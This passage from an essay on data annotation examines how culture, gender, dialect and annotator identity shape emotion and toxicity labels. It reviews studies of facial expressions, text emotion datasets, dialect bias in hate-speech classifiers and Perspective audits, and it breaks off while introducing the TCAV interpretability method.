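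## Emotion labels across cultures

An annotator sees a photograph of a woman looking at her laptop with lowered brows and narrowed eyes, and labels it "angry". The label could be a claim about what she felt, a description of what her face expressed, or a record of how she looked to the annotator. If she was only concentrating, the label is wrong about her feeling but still accurately records the annotator's impression.

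Toxicity labels do not raise this problem in the same way, because the mosque comment has no hidden toxicity for its author to report, whereas the woman did feel something. The error view therefore has a stronger starting point for emotion labels. If faces signal feelings in the same way everywhere, an annotator in any country can be right or wrong about what she felt. Otherwise, the label mostly records what people like the annotator take such a face to mean.

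### Whether faces have a common meaning

The psychologist Paul Ekman supplied the classic evidence that facial expressions of emotion are shared across cultures. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts how researchers asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show the face they would make if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised faces that Americans had posed. Many scientists concluded that anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness each have a universal facial signal.

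Universalists hold that real expressions of an emotion vary around a typical one, which for anger has furrowed brows, wide eyes and tight lips. They attribute larger departures to social norms about showing feelings, efforts to suppress them, and local "dialects" of expression. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, two leading universalists, have moved well beyond Ekman's six emotions. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), they argue that people have dozens of distinct feelings that shade into one another. They deny that a face can diagnose what an individual feels, but maintain that, on average, the link between faces and feelings is similar across cultures.

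*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the case against universal signals. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known constructionist, holds that people build emotions from learned concepts and the situation they are in. On this view, "anger" names a varied category of events. Someone angry about an obstacle may scowl in one setting and smile or laugh in another, because different faces are useful in different settings. The variation is then part of the emotion, and no standard signal underlies it.

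Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on Ekman's six emotions and concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also often express anger in other ways and scowl for other reasons, and researchers have not adequately studied the effects of context and culture. An above-chance link can still produce bad labels. Suppose people are angry 5% of the time, and scowl during 40% of angry moments and 10% of other moments. A scowl is four times as likely when someone is angry, but only about 17% of scowls come from angry people (0.02 ÷ 0.115), so an annotator who labelled every scowl "angry" would be wrong about 83% of the time.

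Even descriptions of the typical angry face differ. Barrett and colleagues compare several, written in the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible muscle movement. All include a lowered brow, but they differ on the mouth. One international study found a core pattern of just a lowered brow and tightened eyelids, which would also fit the woman at her laptop.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. Although an actor's job is to be understood, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. Observers' judgements also changed when they read the scenario along with the photograph, so an annotator who sees only a cropped face may label it differently from one who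 knows what happened.

The constructionists' other main objection is to how experimenters collect answers. Lisa Feldman Barrett's website reports that Westerners choose the expected word for a posed face about 85% of the time when they have a list of emotion words, but that the evidence "dissolves" after slight changes such as removing the list. A list allows people to answer by elimination. Someone who would have described the woman as concentrating will probably pick "angry" if the alternatives are happy, sad, surprised, afraid and disgusted. Annotators for emotion datasets normally work from such a list, so the list may inflate their agreement too. But elimination cannot fully explain the agreement, because people from distant cultures would not eliminate the same words unless they saw something similar in the faces.

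Both sides therefore accept that facial expressions carry some information about feelings and that no expression corresponds to exactly one feeling. They disagree about how much expressions vary and why, which small studies with posed photographs were unlikely to settle.

### Six million videos and one group of raters

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and co-authors, 2020) used 6 million public videos from 144 countries, instead of surveys, to test whether the same expressions accompany the same kinds of event around the world.

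The neural network that measured the expressions first learned them from human ratings. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long. They gave 273,599 ratings, about 1.5 per clip. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) adds that the raters chose from 28 categories and received no training, examples or definitions, because the researchers wanted an average person's impression. The study used the 16 expressions that the network recognised best.

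The network then scored faces in 3 million videos filmed on phones, while another network sorted the videos into 653 contexts, such as weddings and practical jokes. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each of the 16 expressions correlated with each context, then compared the regions' correlations. For example, expressions labelled "awe" were associated with fireworks, and those labelled "triumph" with sport. About 70% of the pattern was common to all the regions.

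The second network might have used people's faces to identify the context, which would make the result circular. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, using only titles and descriptions to identify contexts. The associations were similar but slightly weaker.

In a commentary on the study, Barrett objected that the raters all came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". The study's measurements of people from other cultures could therefore reflect the raters' own beliefs about faces.

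Wrong labels alone would not undermine the main finding. If the raters had labelled faces like the woman's "anger", the network might have found "anger" at chess tournaments on every continent, but chess players everywhere would still make similar faces. The researchers could replace the emotion words with numbers without changing the 70%. Cowen relied on this distinction in his reply to Scientific American, saying that the study does not claim to infer what anybody feels and that the same face at a sporting event might go with a more positive feeling in one culture than in another.

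The objection is stronger for differences that the raters' categories could not capture. Suppose Brazilians and Koreans celebrate with different facial expressions, and raters in India call both "joy". The network would learn to treat the two expressions alike, and the results would show a similarity that isn't there. The network would also miss any local expression that the list had no word for. Errors in the labels could instead hide real similarities, so it is hard to say whether the true figure is above or below 70%.

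Cowen and Prasad report that the network performed consistently across the demographic groups in a separate set of photographs, which is evidence that it works about equally well on different people's faces. This comparison does not test whether annotators in another country would have labelled those faces differently, which was Barrett's point.

### Separate labels for each country

In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier networks for learning from ratings in a single culture with categories fixed in advance. To address this, the team, which again included Cowen and Keltner, collected ratings in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela, in four languages.

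They also wanted to separate the expression from the person making it, because a person's age, gender, clothes and surroundings can influence a label. They showed 5,833 people a selection of 4,659 photographs of faces and asked them to copy each expression in front of a webcam. Each expression therefore appeared on the faces of many randomly chosen people who had little else in common. The participants rated what each expression meant, using 48 terms for emotions and mental states, and another 7,957 people rated copies made in their own country.

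Brooks and colleagues then trained a network to predict from a copy how people in each country had rated the expression on average. It had 288 outputs, one for each of the 48 terms in each of the six countries, and no information about which terms were translations of each other. If Venezuelans had used *enojo* ("anger") for faces that Americans considered joyful, the network could have learned that as easily as the expected match.

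The study found 28 patterns of facial movement with a reliable meaning in at least one country, and 21 of these had very similar meanings in all six countries. For 12 of the 21, including anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness, people in every country used the most direct translation of the same word. Other patterns varied in meaning between countries. One meant "awkwardness" in three countries, "determination" in Ethiopia and "craving" in Venezuela.

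Overall, the meanings were 63% the same across countries. The other 37% includes imperfect translation and sampling error as well as any cultural difference. Sampling error is a particular concern for Ethiopia, where only 149 people did the copying task and each rated about 200 expressions. As with the toxicity ratings, a few unusual people could shift a national average. Comparing only India, South Africa and the United States, where everyone used English terms, would at least remove translation as an explanation.

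These results are good evidence that observers in the six countries perceive facial expressions in broadly similar ways, at least for common emotions. Barrett's point about word lists still applies, since participants had to choose from the 48 terms. The participants all had webcams and internet access, so they may also have learned some of the same conventions from films and social media. That is less likely to explain the much older results from Papua New Guinea. Each country's averages combine about 15 people's ratings per photograph, compared with one or two ratings per clip in the video study, so two countries can agree closely on average even if individual annotators in both often disagree.

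### What people feel and what they show

Neither study asked the people in the original videos and photographs what they had felt. Cowen and colleagues collected such reports by showing 2,185 short videos to people mainly in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants recorded their faces as they watched and then reported their feelings in English or Japanese, choosing from 34 categories. Annotators in the United States labelled the 45,231 recorded reactions, as did a network trained on labels from English speakers in India. The study therefore measured felt, expressed and perceived emotion separately.

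People reported very similar feelings across languages. For amusement, fear, interest and sadness, English and Japanese ratings of the same videos correlated at above 0.9, after adjusting for disagreement within each language.

Facial expressions differed more between the two countries. The researchers trained a statistical model to use the average facial reaction to a video to predict the average feeling it produced. They then tested whether a model trained on one country's reactions worked in the other. The table gives the correlations between predicted and reported feelings.

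| Model trained in | Tested in | Original expressions | After adjusting for intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 0.70 | – |
| Japan | United States | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Japan | Japan | 0.80 | – |
| United States | Japan | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The American model was useless in Japan until the researchers standardized each kind of expression within each country, subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This helped because the two groups moved their faces in similar ways but with different intensity. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan. A Japanese viewer's slight smile may therefore accompany as much amusement as an American's broad grin, and an annotator used to American faces could easily label it "neutral".

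Cowen and colleagues checked whether this gap arose because annotators were worse at reading Japanese faces, and found that the North American and European participants' faces also physically moved more. A bigger weakness is that the Japanese results come from only 61 people, who each watched about 274 videos. The instructions also told everyone to use their faces expressively, because some participants in a pilot had held back. People in the two cultures may have followed that instruction to different degrees, so the size of the gap in everyday life is uncertain.

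The results for individuals support the constructionists' warnings about reading feelings from faces. A single American's facial reaction to a video correlated at only 0.26 with the average feeling the video produced among Americans, and the figure for Japan was 0.14. The much higher correlations in the table come from averaging many people's faces. Emotion datasets usually label individual faces, where the link to feeling is weakest.

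There is less direct evidence about whether Japanese and American observers perceive the same thing in a face, because this study had no Japanese annotators. The review *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that people in East Asian cultures are often significantly less accurate than Westerners at recognising fear, surprise, anger and disgust. But if the test photographs follow a Western idea of what fear looks like, an East Asian participant whose answer is marked wrong may have a different idea of how fear is expressed rather than trouble recognising it.

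An emotion label can record what a person expresses, what an observer perceives, or what a person feels. Culture has its clearest effect on expression, mainly on its intensity. It also affects perception, though less for anger or sadness than for awkwardness or determination. The feelings people named varied least across cultures, at least when they watched the same short videos. Studies that use a fixed set of videos largely leave out other differences, since people in different cultures may also face different situations or judge the same situation differently.

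### Labels for men's and women's faces

Perceived emotion can also depend on who is in the photograph. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, compared the labels given to men and women whose faces showed similar muscle movements. They found significant gender differences in many datasets, especially in the "happy" and "angry" labels. Annotators were more likely to call women happy and men angry.

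Women may smile more than men in photographs, so a dataset that labels more women than men "happy" could be accurate. Holding the muscle movements constant accounts for this. If a difference remains, it suggests that annotators are relying on expectations about men and women. However, the comparison depends on measuring the movements accurately. If women's smiles are slightly broader and the detection software misses this, some of the apparent bias will be a real difference in expression.

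A more diverse rater pool would not necessarily help, because annotators of every background may share the expectation. Brooks and colleagues' mimicry method addresses this problem by showing each expression on both men's and women's faces. Race raises similar concerns. Nazanin Andalibi, an information scientist, told Scientific American that some algorithms associate Black faces with negative emotions no matter how much the person smiles.

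### Emotion in text

Annotators of text have to infer the writer's feeling from words alone. GoEmotions, which Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues released in 2020, contains about 58,000 English Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Its 82 annotators were native English speakers in India. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared these annotators' labels with the majority's.

In 2022 the labelling company Surge AI checked 1,000 of the comments and judged 308 of them mislabelled. In one, the commenter sarcastically says "yay" to cold McDonald's food and calls it their favourite, but the dataset labelled it "love". Surge AI attributed the errors to annotators being unfamiliar with American idioms and references, and seeing each comment without the discussion around it.

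The error view fits many of these cases well. The writer of the food comment was being sarcastic, so a reader who takes it literally has misunderstood it. But Surge AI sells labelling services, so it had a commercial reason to find fault. Its check also cannot show how much of the problem came from using annotators in India, because Americans who saw the same comments without context would have made mistakes too. A fair test would give both groups the same comments and instructions.

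Newer datasets rely more on local annotators. BRIGHTER, released by Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues in 2025, contains texts in 28 languages, labelled by fluent speakers of each. Many of the languages are from Africa and Asia and had little earlier data. Local annotators are less likely to misread idioms. However, as in ToxiREX, each language has different texts, so the rates of "anger" in two languages are not directly comparable.

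BRIGHTER's annotators labelled which emotions most people would think the writer was feeling. These labels measure perceived emotion indirectly, because annotators have to predict other people's perceptions. An annotator who recognises a private joke should leave out the amusement if most readers would miss it. The categories (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) are Ekman's six basic emotions under nearly the same names. Although the annotators were local, the concepts they applied came from a theory about facial expressions, and someone had to find words for those concepts in each language.

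### Translating emotion words

An emotion word and its translation often differ in meaning. Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, studied this in 2,474 languages by looking for single words that name more than one concept. In Persian, for instance, *ænduh* can mean grief or regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* can mean grief or anxiety. When many languages use one word for two concepts, the researchers take this as a sign that speakers see the concepts as related.

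They used these shared words to build a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families. The networks differed considerably, and geographically closer families had more similar ones. But all the families tended to separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and emotions that stir up the body from those that do not.

Translating a label can change a dataset's results even if annotators in both countries understand every text in the same way. If the Persian version of a task uses *ænduh* for "grief", annotators may also apply it to texts about regret, which would make the Persian data seem to contain more grief. But using one word for two emotions is only indirect evidence of how people think about them. English speakers use "funny" for both amusing and strange things and seldom confuse the two, so a note in the guidelines might be enough to keep annotators from labeling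 regret as grief.

In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) compared broader qualities of words, using existing lists of human ratings for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how stirring it is) and dominance (how much it suggests being in control). Researchers also use emotion word lists to audit toxicity classifiers, so differences between languages could affect those audits.

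Their method represents each word as a point in a mathematical space, where words with similar uses lie close together. For each language, they found the direction in which ratings rise most consistently, for example from unpleasant words to pleasant ones. They then placed the languages in a common space and measured how similar the directions were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. The table gives 95% intervals.

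| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | – |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | – |

Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared while arousal and dominance differ more. This pattern is clear for English and Polish, but for Polish and French the valence and arousal intervals are almost the same. The French list had only about 1,000 usable words, compared with more than 13,000 for English. A direction estimated from fewer words is less precise, so the size of the list may partly explain the lower French figures. The paper's prediction scores for French also match the English ones to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

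To explain why the directions differed, the researchers grouped the words responsible. High arousal was associated with killing and hospitals in Polish, and with sightseeing and bright colours in English. These associations may not reflect national character, because the lists contained different words, and the researchers warn that some of the groups are artefacts of the texts used to build the word space.

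Another study raises similar doubts about arousal. When Cowen and colleagues asked people to rate how pleasant and how arousing their videos were, the English and Japanese ratings correlated at 0.74 for pleasantness but at about −0.07, effectively zero, for arousal. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the same people rated both qualities. The Japanese question may have meant something slightly different, or the two groups may find different things arousing. Either way, English arousal labels for these videos would not have predicted the Japanese ones, even though the two groups largely agreed about which videos were amusing, frightening or sad.

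## Whether trained models take on their annotators' concept

Many people expect that training a model on combined labels will cancel out individual quirks and leave what the annotators have in common. Many others expect training to lock the majority's concept into the model, which then applies it to millions of posts. Both can happen in the same model, because training affects random slips and systematic disagreement differently.

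### What training averages out

A classifier learns by adjusting its scores to fit the training labels. If it cannot tell certain posts apart, it has to give them all the same score. Suppose that a share q of those posts carry the label "toxic" and the classifier scores them all at s. Under the usual measure of error, its average error is

−[q × log(s) + (1 − q) × log(1 − s)]

This is smallest when s equals q, so the classifier learns the share of similar posts that the dataset calls toxic.

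Random slips mostly disappear in this process. If every annotator considers 1,000 similar posts toxic but enters the wrong label 15% of the time, the majority label from five annotators per post is wrong for about 27 posts. The classifier learns a score of about 0.97 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, flags all 1,000, which makes it more consistent than any of its annotators.

Systematic disagreement does not cancel out. In the earlier example of 200 posts about Muslims, majority votes produced about 33 "toxic" labels with non-Muslim annotators and about 167 with Muslim ones. A classifier that recognises this kind of post will learn to score these posts at about 0.16 from the first set of labels and 0.84 from the second, so it will flag none of them in the first case and all 200 in the second. Training on the proportion of "toxic" votes (30% and 70%) would give the same result.

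All this assumes that the classifier can recognise the disputed posts. If it cannot distinguish them from 800 other posts about Muslims that everybody calls harmless, it treats all 1,000 posts alike. The share of "toxic" labels among them is 3% with non-Muslim annotators and 17% with Muslim ones, too low in either case for the classifier to flag any. A crude model can therefore give the same results whoever labelled its data, because it has not learned anybody's concept well.

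### Same comments, different annotators

The most direct test is to train models on the same texts, each with labels from a different group of annotators. If each model takes on its annotators' concept, it should predict new labels from that group better than a model trained on another group's labels.

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested this with men's and women's toxicity ratings of Wikipedia comments. They trained ten simple word-counting classifiers on men's ratings and ten on women's, then measured sensitivity, the share of comments labelled toxic that a classifier flags. When tested on men's labels, the men's classifiers scored 0.46 and the women's 0.47. When tested on women's labels, they scored 0.42 and 0.43. Switching the test labels therefore changed sensitivity by 0.04, compared with 0.01 for switching the training labels.

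In Binns and colleagues' results, both kinds of classifier had lower sensitivity for women's labels, meaning that they missed more of the comments that women called toxic. Accuracy on non-toxic comments was similar for both sexes, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that the classifiers wrongly flag more speech that women find acceptable. Women's labels may also have been harder to predict because fewer women provided them. Each comment had ten annotators, and under 30% of the workforce was female, so the women's label for a typical comment came from about three people and the men's label from five or six.

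*Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) used the same number of annotators from each group, six per comment, to judge whether Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. For each group, the researchers trained 20 classifiers based on DistilBERT, a small language model. The table gives their average F1 scores.

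| Test labels from | Model trained on the same group | Model trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.846 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.768 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.818 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.861 |

The models' performance did not differ significantly by annotators' gender. It did differ by language, age and education, but in each case one group's model did better on both groups' labels. For example, models trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels better than models trained on non-native speakers' labels did. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that native speakers are better at identifying personal attacks. Native speakers may also have had a lower threshold for calling something an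 attack, since models trained on their labels caught more of the attacks in every test set.

Averaging the two rows for each trait cancels these general advantages and leaves the benefit of training and testing on the same group. That benefit is 0.004 for gender, 0.007 for first language, 0.008 for education and 0.016 for age. For the classifiers that Binns and colleagues trained, the same calculation gives zero. So models may pick up something specific to their annotators, but the effect is only about one point out of 100. Nobody chose these comments for being about young people or non-native speakers, so the groups may have had little to disagree about.

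### Models from three rater pools

Goyal and colleagues had more suitable data, because two-thirds of their 25,500 comments mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people. They trained a separate model on the ratings from each of their three annotator pools and tested all three models on existing datasets. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

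| Test set | Control pool's model | LGBTQ pool's model | African American pool's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck (short test cases for hate speech) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments (news comments) | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The gaps were tiny on the synthetic sentences and larger on the other two sets, where the ranking reversed. The LGBTQ pool's model was the best on HateCheck and the worst on Civil Comments. It is unclear how much of this comes from the annotators. Retraining a model on the same labels from a different random starting point also changes its results, and that variation can't be measured with only one model per pool. The test labels also came from people outside the three pools, so a high score shows agreement with those people, not with the pool whose labels trained the model.

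Individual comments give a better idea of what the models learned. Goyal and colleagues picked examples from the comments on which the models differed most. One comment, which supported LGBT rights and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin, got a toxicity score of 0.52 from the control model and 0.12 from the LGBTQ pool's model. Another, which listed homicide figures by race, got 0.18 from the control model and 0.39 from the African American pool's model. In both cases, the model trained on labels from the group under discussion gave a score closer to what one would expect from that group. But with examples selected this way, even random differences between models would produce some that seem meaningful.

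The researchers also checked whether the models gave harmless sentences containing an identity term lower toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it. The LGBTQ pool's model did better than the control model on "queer" and "homosexual", and slightly better on "gay". In-group knowledge could explain those results. It less obviously explains why both specialised models beat the control model on "muslim", since the researchers had recruited neither pool for knowledge of Islam.

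### In-group labels and newer models

In 2025, Suvarna and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on three versions of the ModelCitizens labels. They then tested each resulting model on 669 new posts, counting the in-group's label as correct.

| Training labels | Accuracy on in-group labels |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
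| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Both groups combined | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

In-group labels worked best, but they led out-group labels by only about 19 posts and combined labels by two. Training on out-group labels alone produced almost three-quarters of the improvement over the original model. Most of what the model learned was therefore common to both groups or related to the format of the task.

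In the full dataset, the two groups' labels differ on 27.5% of posts. A model that reproduced the out-group's labels perfectly would therefore match the in-group's about 72.5% of the time, which is almost exactly what the out-group version achieved. The in-group version scored far below the 100% that a perfect copy of the in-group's labels would get, but no model could have reached 100%, because each label comes from three annotators and much of the difference between labels is chance. Suvarna and colleagues didn't report how well the versions matched out-group labels, so the in-group labels may have been better training data in general.

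Ratings can also affect what a chatbot writes. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from different groups, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two responses. Models trained on women's ratings improved by 3.4 percentage points more on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness improved by 5.0 points more with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and by 4.7 points more with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

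In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the larger improvement. The models may have learned how strict their raters were without learning much about what each group objects to. Each person also rated only five of the 1,761 responses, and a response had about three raters on average, so many responses rated by Black participants would have had no White rater, or the reverse. The groups' training sets could therefore differ in their texts as well as their annotators, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

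Ali and colleagues also found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. These experiments don't show what happens in systems with a separate reward model, a model that learns to predict people's ratings and then scores a chatbot's responses during training. Ali and colleagues point out that a single reward model usually assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so in principle it should favour the majority as a toxicity classifier does.

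### African American English

The best-known case of a model reproducing a bias in its labels concerns dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using software trained on tweets from places of known racial make-up. The probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

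The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted false positives, tweets that the classifier flagged although annotators had not.

| Training collection | Label | False positives, African American English | False positives, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Annotators had labeled these tweets inoffensive, so the classifiers judged them more harshly than the annotators did. This can happen when a classifier relies on a single word. If annotators label 90% of the tweets containing a certain word offensive, a classifier that looks only at that word will also flag the harmless 10%. This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. In the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), probably because annotators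 had labeled most of the African American English tweets "offensive" and the classifier flagged nearly all of them.

The pattern also appeared in new tweets. In a collection of 56 million, both classifiers flagged tweets in African American English about twice as often as tweets in White-aligned English. In another collection, where authors had reported their own race, the classifier with the smaller training set rated tweets by African Americans offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by White authors. Calling this bias assumes that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, an assumption the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

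The annotators' share of the bias is also uncertain. The tweets in the smaller collection were found by searching for terms listed in a database of hate speech. If some of those terms are slurs that African Americans also use among themselves, the search would have gathered an unusual sample of tweets in the dialect, many of them containing words that outsiders find offensive. A classifier could then associate the dialect with offensiveness even if its annotators had judged every tweet fairly.

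An experiment on 1,351 of the tweets shows that annotators did contribute. Sap and colleagues gave separate groups of workers the tweets alone, with their likely dialect, or with a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Workers without extra information said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend somebody. This fell to 33.1% among workers given the dialect and 30.1% among those prompted to consider race. The race prompt also reduced the share that workers found offensive themselves from 26.9% to 18.0%, but the dialect information made no significant difference.

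Because the tweets were the same, the information must have caused the change. The researchers acknowledge that part of the change may have come from the workers' wish not to appear prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were White. The researchers did not train a new classifier on the revised labels, so it is unknown how much those labels would have narrowed the gap in false positives.

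### Whose judgements Perspective matched

Perspective is harder to study because Jigsaw never documented its annotators. Researchers can only compare its scores with other people's judgements. In 2019, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxicity and an equivalent phrase in African American English, which uses "his ass" for "him", at 95%.

In their study of annotators' beliefs, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores on 571 posts with ratings from different groups of annotators. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For posts in African American English, the scores matched women's ratings better than men's, and matched the ratings of people who value "correct" English better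 than those of people who do not. They also matched White annotators' ratings slightly better than Black annotators' ratings, but that difference was not significant.

Sap and colleagues read the first result as a sign that Perspective underestimates anti-Black racism much as people with racist beliefs do. A correlation cannot show that, because it measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether either is too low. The result could also arise if people who reject racist beliefs gave nearly every anti-Black post a high rating, because their ratings would then hardly vary and scores of any kind would correlate with them weakly. The researchers describe this part of their work as a pilot study.

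Goyal and colleagues report that, on disputed comments, Perspective's scores were usually closer to the control pool's ratings than to the specialised pool's. In the 12 examples they print, the score is closer to the control pool's share of "toxic" votes in eight, closer to the specialised pool's in three, and halfway between in one. This is only a rough comparison, because a Perspective score is not a prediction of vote shares.

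*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* provides the most recent evidence. It compared Perspective's identity attack scores with the share of in-group annotators who would report a post containing a slur. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the author was an outsider and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. Perspective gave every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40. For the f-word, the gap was about 0.3 either way. For the b-word, Perspective matched annotators slightly better when they assumed the author was a woman.

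These gaps may have causes other than Perspective's annotators. Perspective's only input is the text, so it gives a post the same score whoever wrote it, and different annotators would not have changed that. One of its worst errors was on a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once that used the British slang term for them. Perspective scored the post 0.70 above the share of annotators who wanted it reported. Too little British English in the training data would explain that error as well as prejudice would.

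Perspective is still running but will close, and Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After that, researchers will still be able to compare those scores with labels from new groups of people, but they won't be able to test Perspective on new sentences, such as pairs that differ only in dialect.

### When the scorer becomes the measure

Any skew in a scorer carries over into the audits that use it. Suppose two chatbots each write 1,000 harmless replies. The first writes 200 of them in African American English and the second writes none. If an auditor scores the replies with the classifier trained on the smaller tweet collection, and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it will flag about 165 of the first chatbot's replies (200 × 0.463 + 800 × 0.09) and 90 of the second's. The first chatbot will look almost twice as toxic, and its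 developer could improve the result by training it to avoid the dialect.

Two prominent tests of language models have used Perspective in this role. RealToxicityPrompts measures how often models continue a piece of text in a toxic way, and the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) ranks models on toxicity, among other things. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. HELM's toxicity ranking of 37 models also changed. The texts were identical, so the differences came entirely from the scorer. Jigsaw had retrained Perspective without publishing what had changed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether new annotators were part of the reason.

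An auditor can ask people for labels instead, but the result then depends on whom the auditor asks. Goyal and colleagues point out that the annotators of a standard test set in effect decide which toxicity model counts as best. In ModelCitizens, a model that perfectly reproduced the in-group's labels would score only about 72.5% in an audit based on the out-group's labels.

Suvarna and colleagues used in-group labels from the ModelCitizens dataset to audit moderation tools. Perspective matched these labels on 58.6% of posts, OpenAI's moderation tool on 63.6% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 68.7%. These are poor results, since about 60% of the posts are non-toxic and a tool that called everything harmless would have beaten Perspective. But the results do not show that the tools had learned an outsider's concept of toxicity. The tools' developers used other definitions and other kinds of training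 text, and most of the ModelCitizens posts include conversation written by a language model. Scoring the tools against out-group labels for the same posts would have shown whether they matched outsiders' labels better or were just bad at this material.

### Separating the annotators from the texts

Goyal and colleagues have published all their ratings, so much of the data needed for a test already exists. Researchers could train 20 models on each pool's ratings, from different random starting points, and test each model against every pool's ratings of comments left out of training. They could then shuffle the 15 annotators of each comment into three random groups and repeat the process. If models from the real pools matched their own pool's ratings no better than models from the shuffled groups matched theirs, the pools' identities would have made no detectable difference. The comparison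 would be most informative for comments that mention African Americans or LGBTQ people.

To measure the effect of the texts, researchers need to keep the annotators the same and vary how they collect posts. To study dialect bias, for example, one group of people could label both a random sample of tweets and a sample found by searching for slurs. If only the classifier trained on the second sample flagged too much African American English, the cause would be the search, and recruiting different annotators would do little to fix the problem.

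## Whether concept-based explanations take on their annotators' concept

Suppose a news site uses a model to choose which comments readers see first, and an auditor wants to know whether it ranks toxic ones higher. The model has no output for toxicity, so the auditor gathers comments that people have labelled toxic and looks for what the model's internal representations of them have in common. Because the model is already trained, these labels can change what the auditor concludes about it but not how it behaves.

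### From labelled examples to a TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method for this, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Their running example is testing whether stripes affect the output of an image classifier that recognises zebras. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations in one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector, v, is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped side. A simpler version subtracts the average activations for the random pictures from the average for the striped ones.

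The next step measures how the network's "zebra" score responds to a small move along that vector:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a stands for the activations that a picture x produces, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the "zebra" score. The gradient, ∇h, records how fast the score rises as each activation increases. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this is true:

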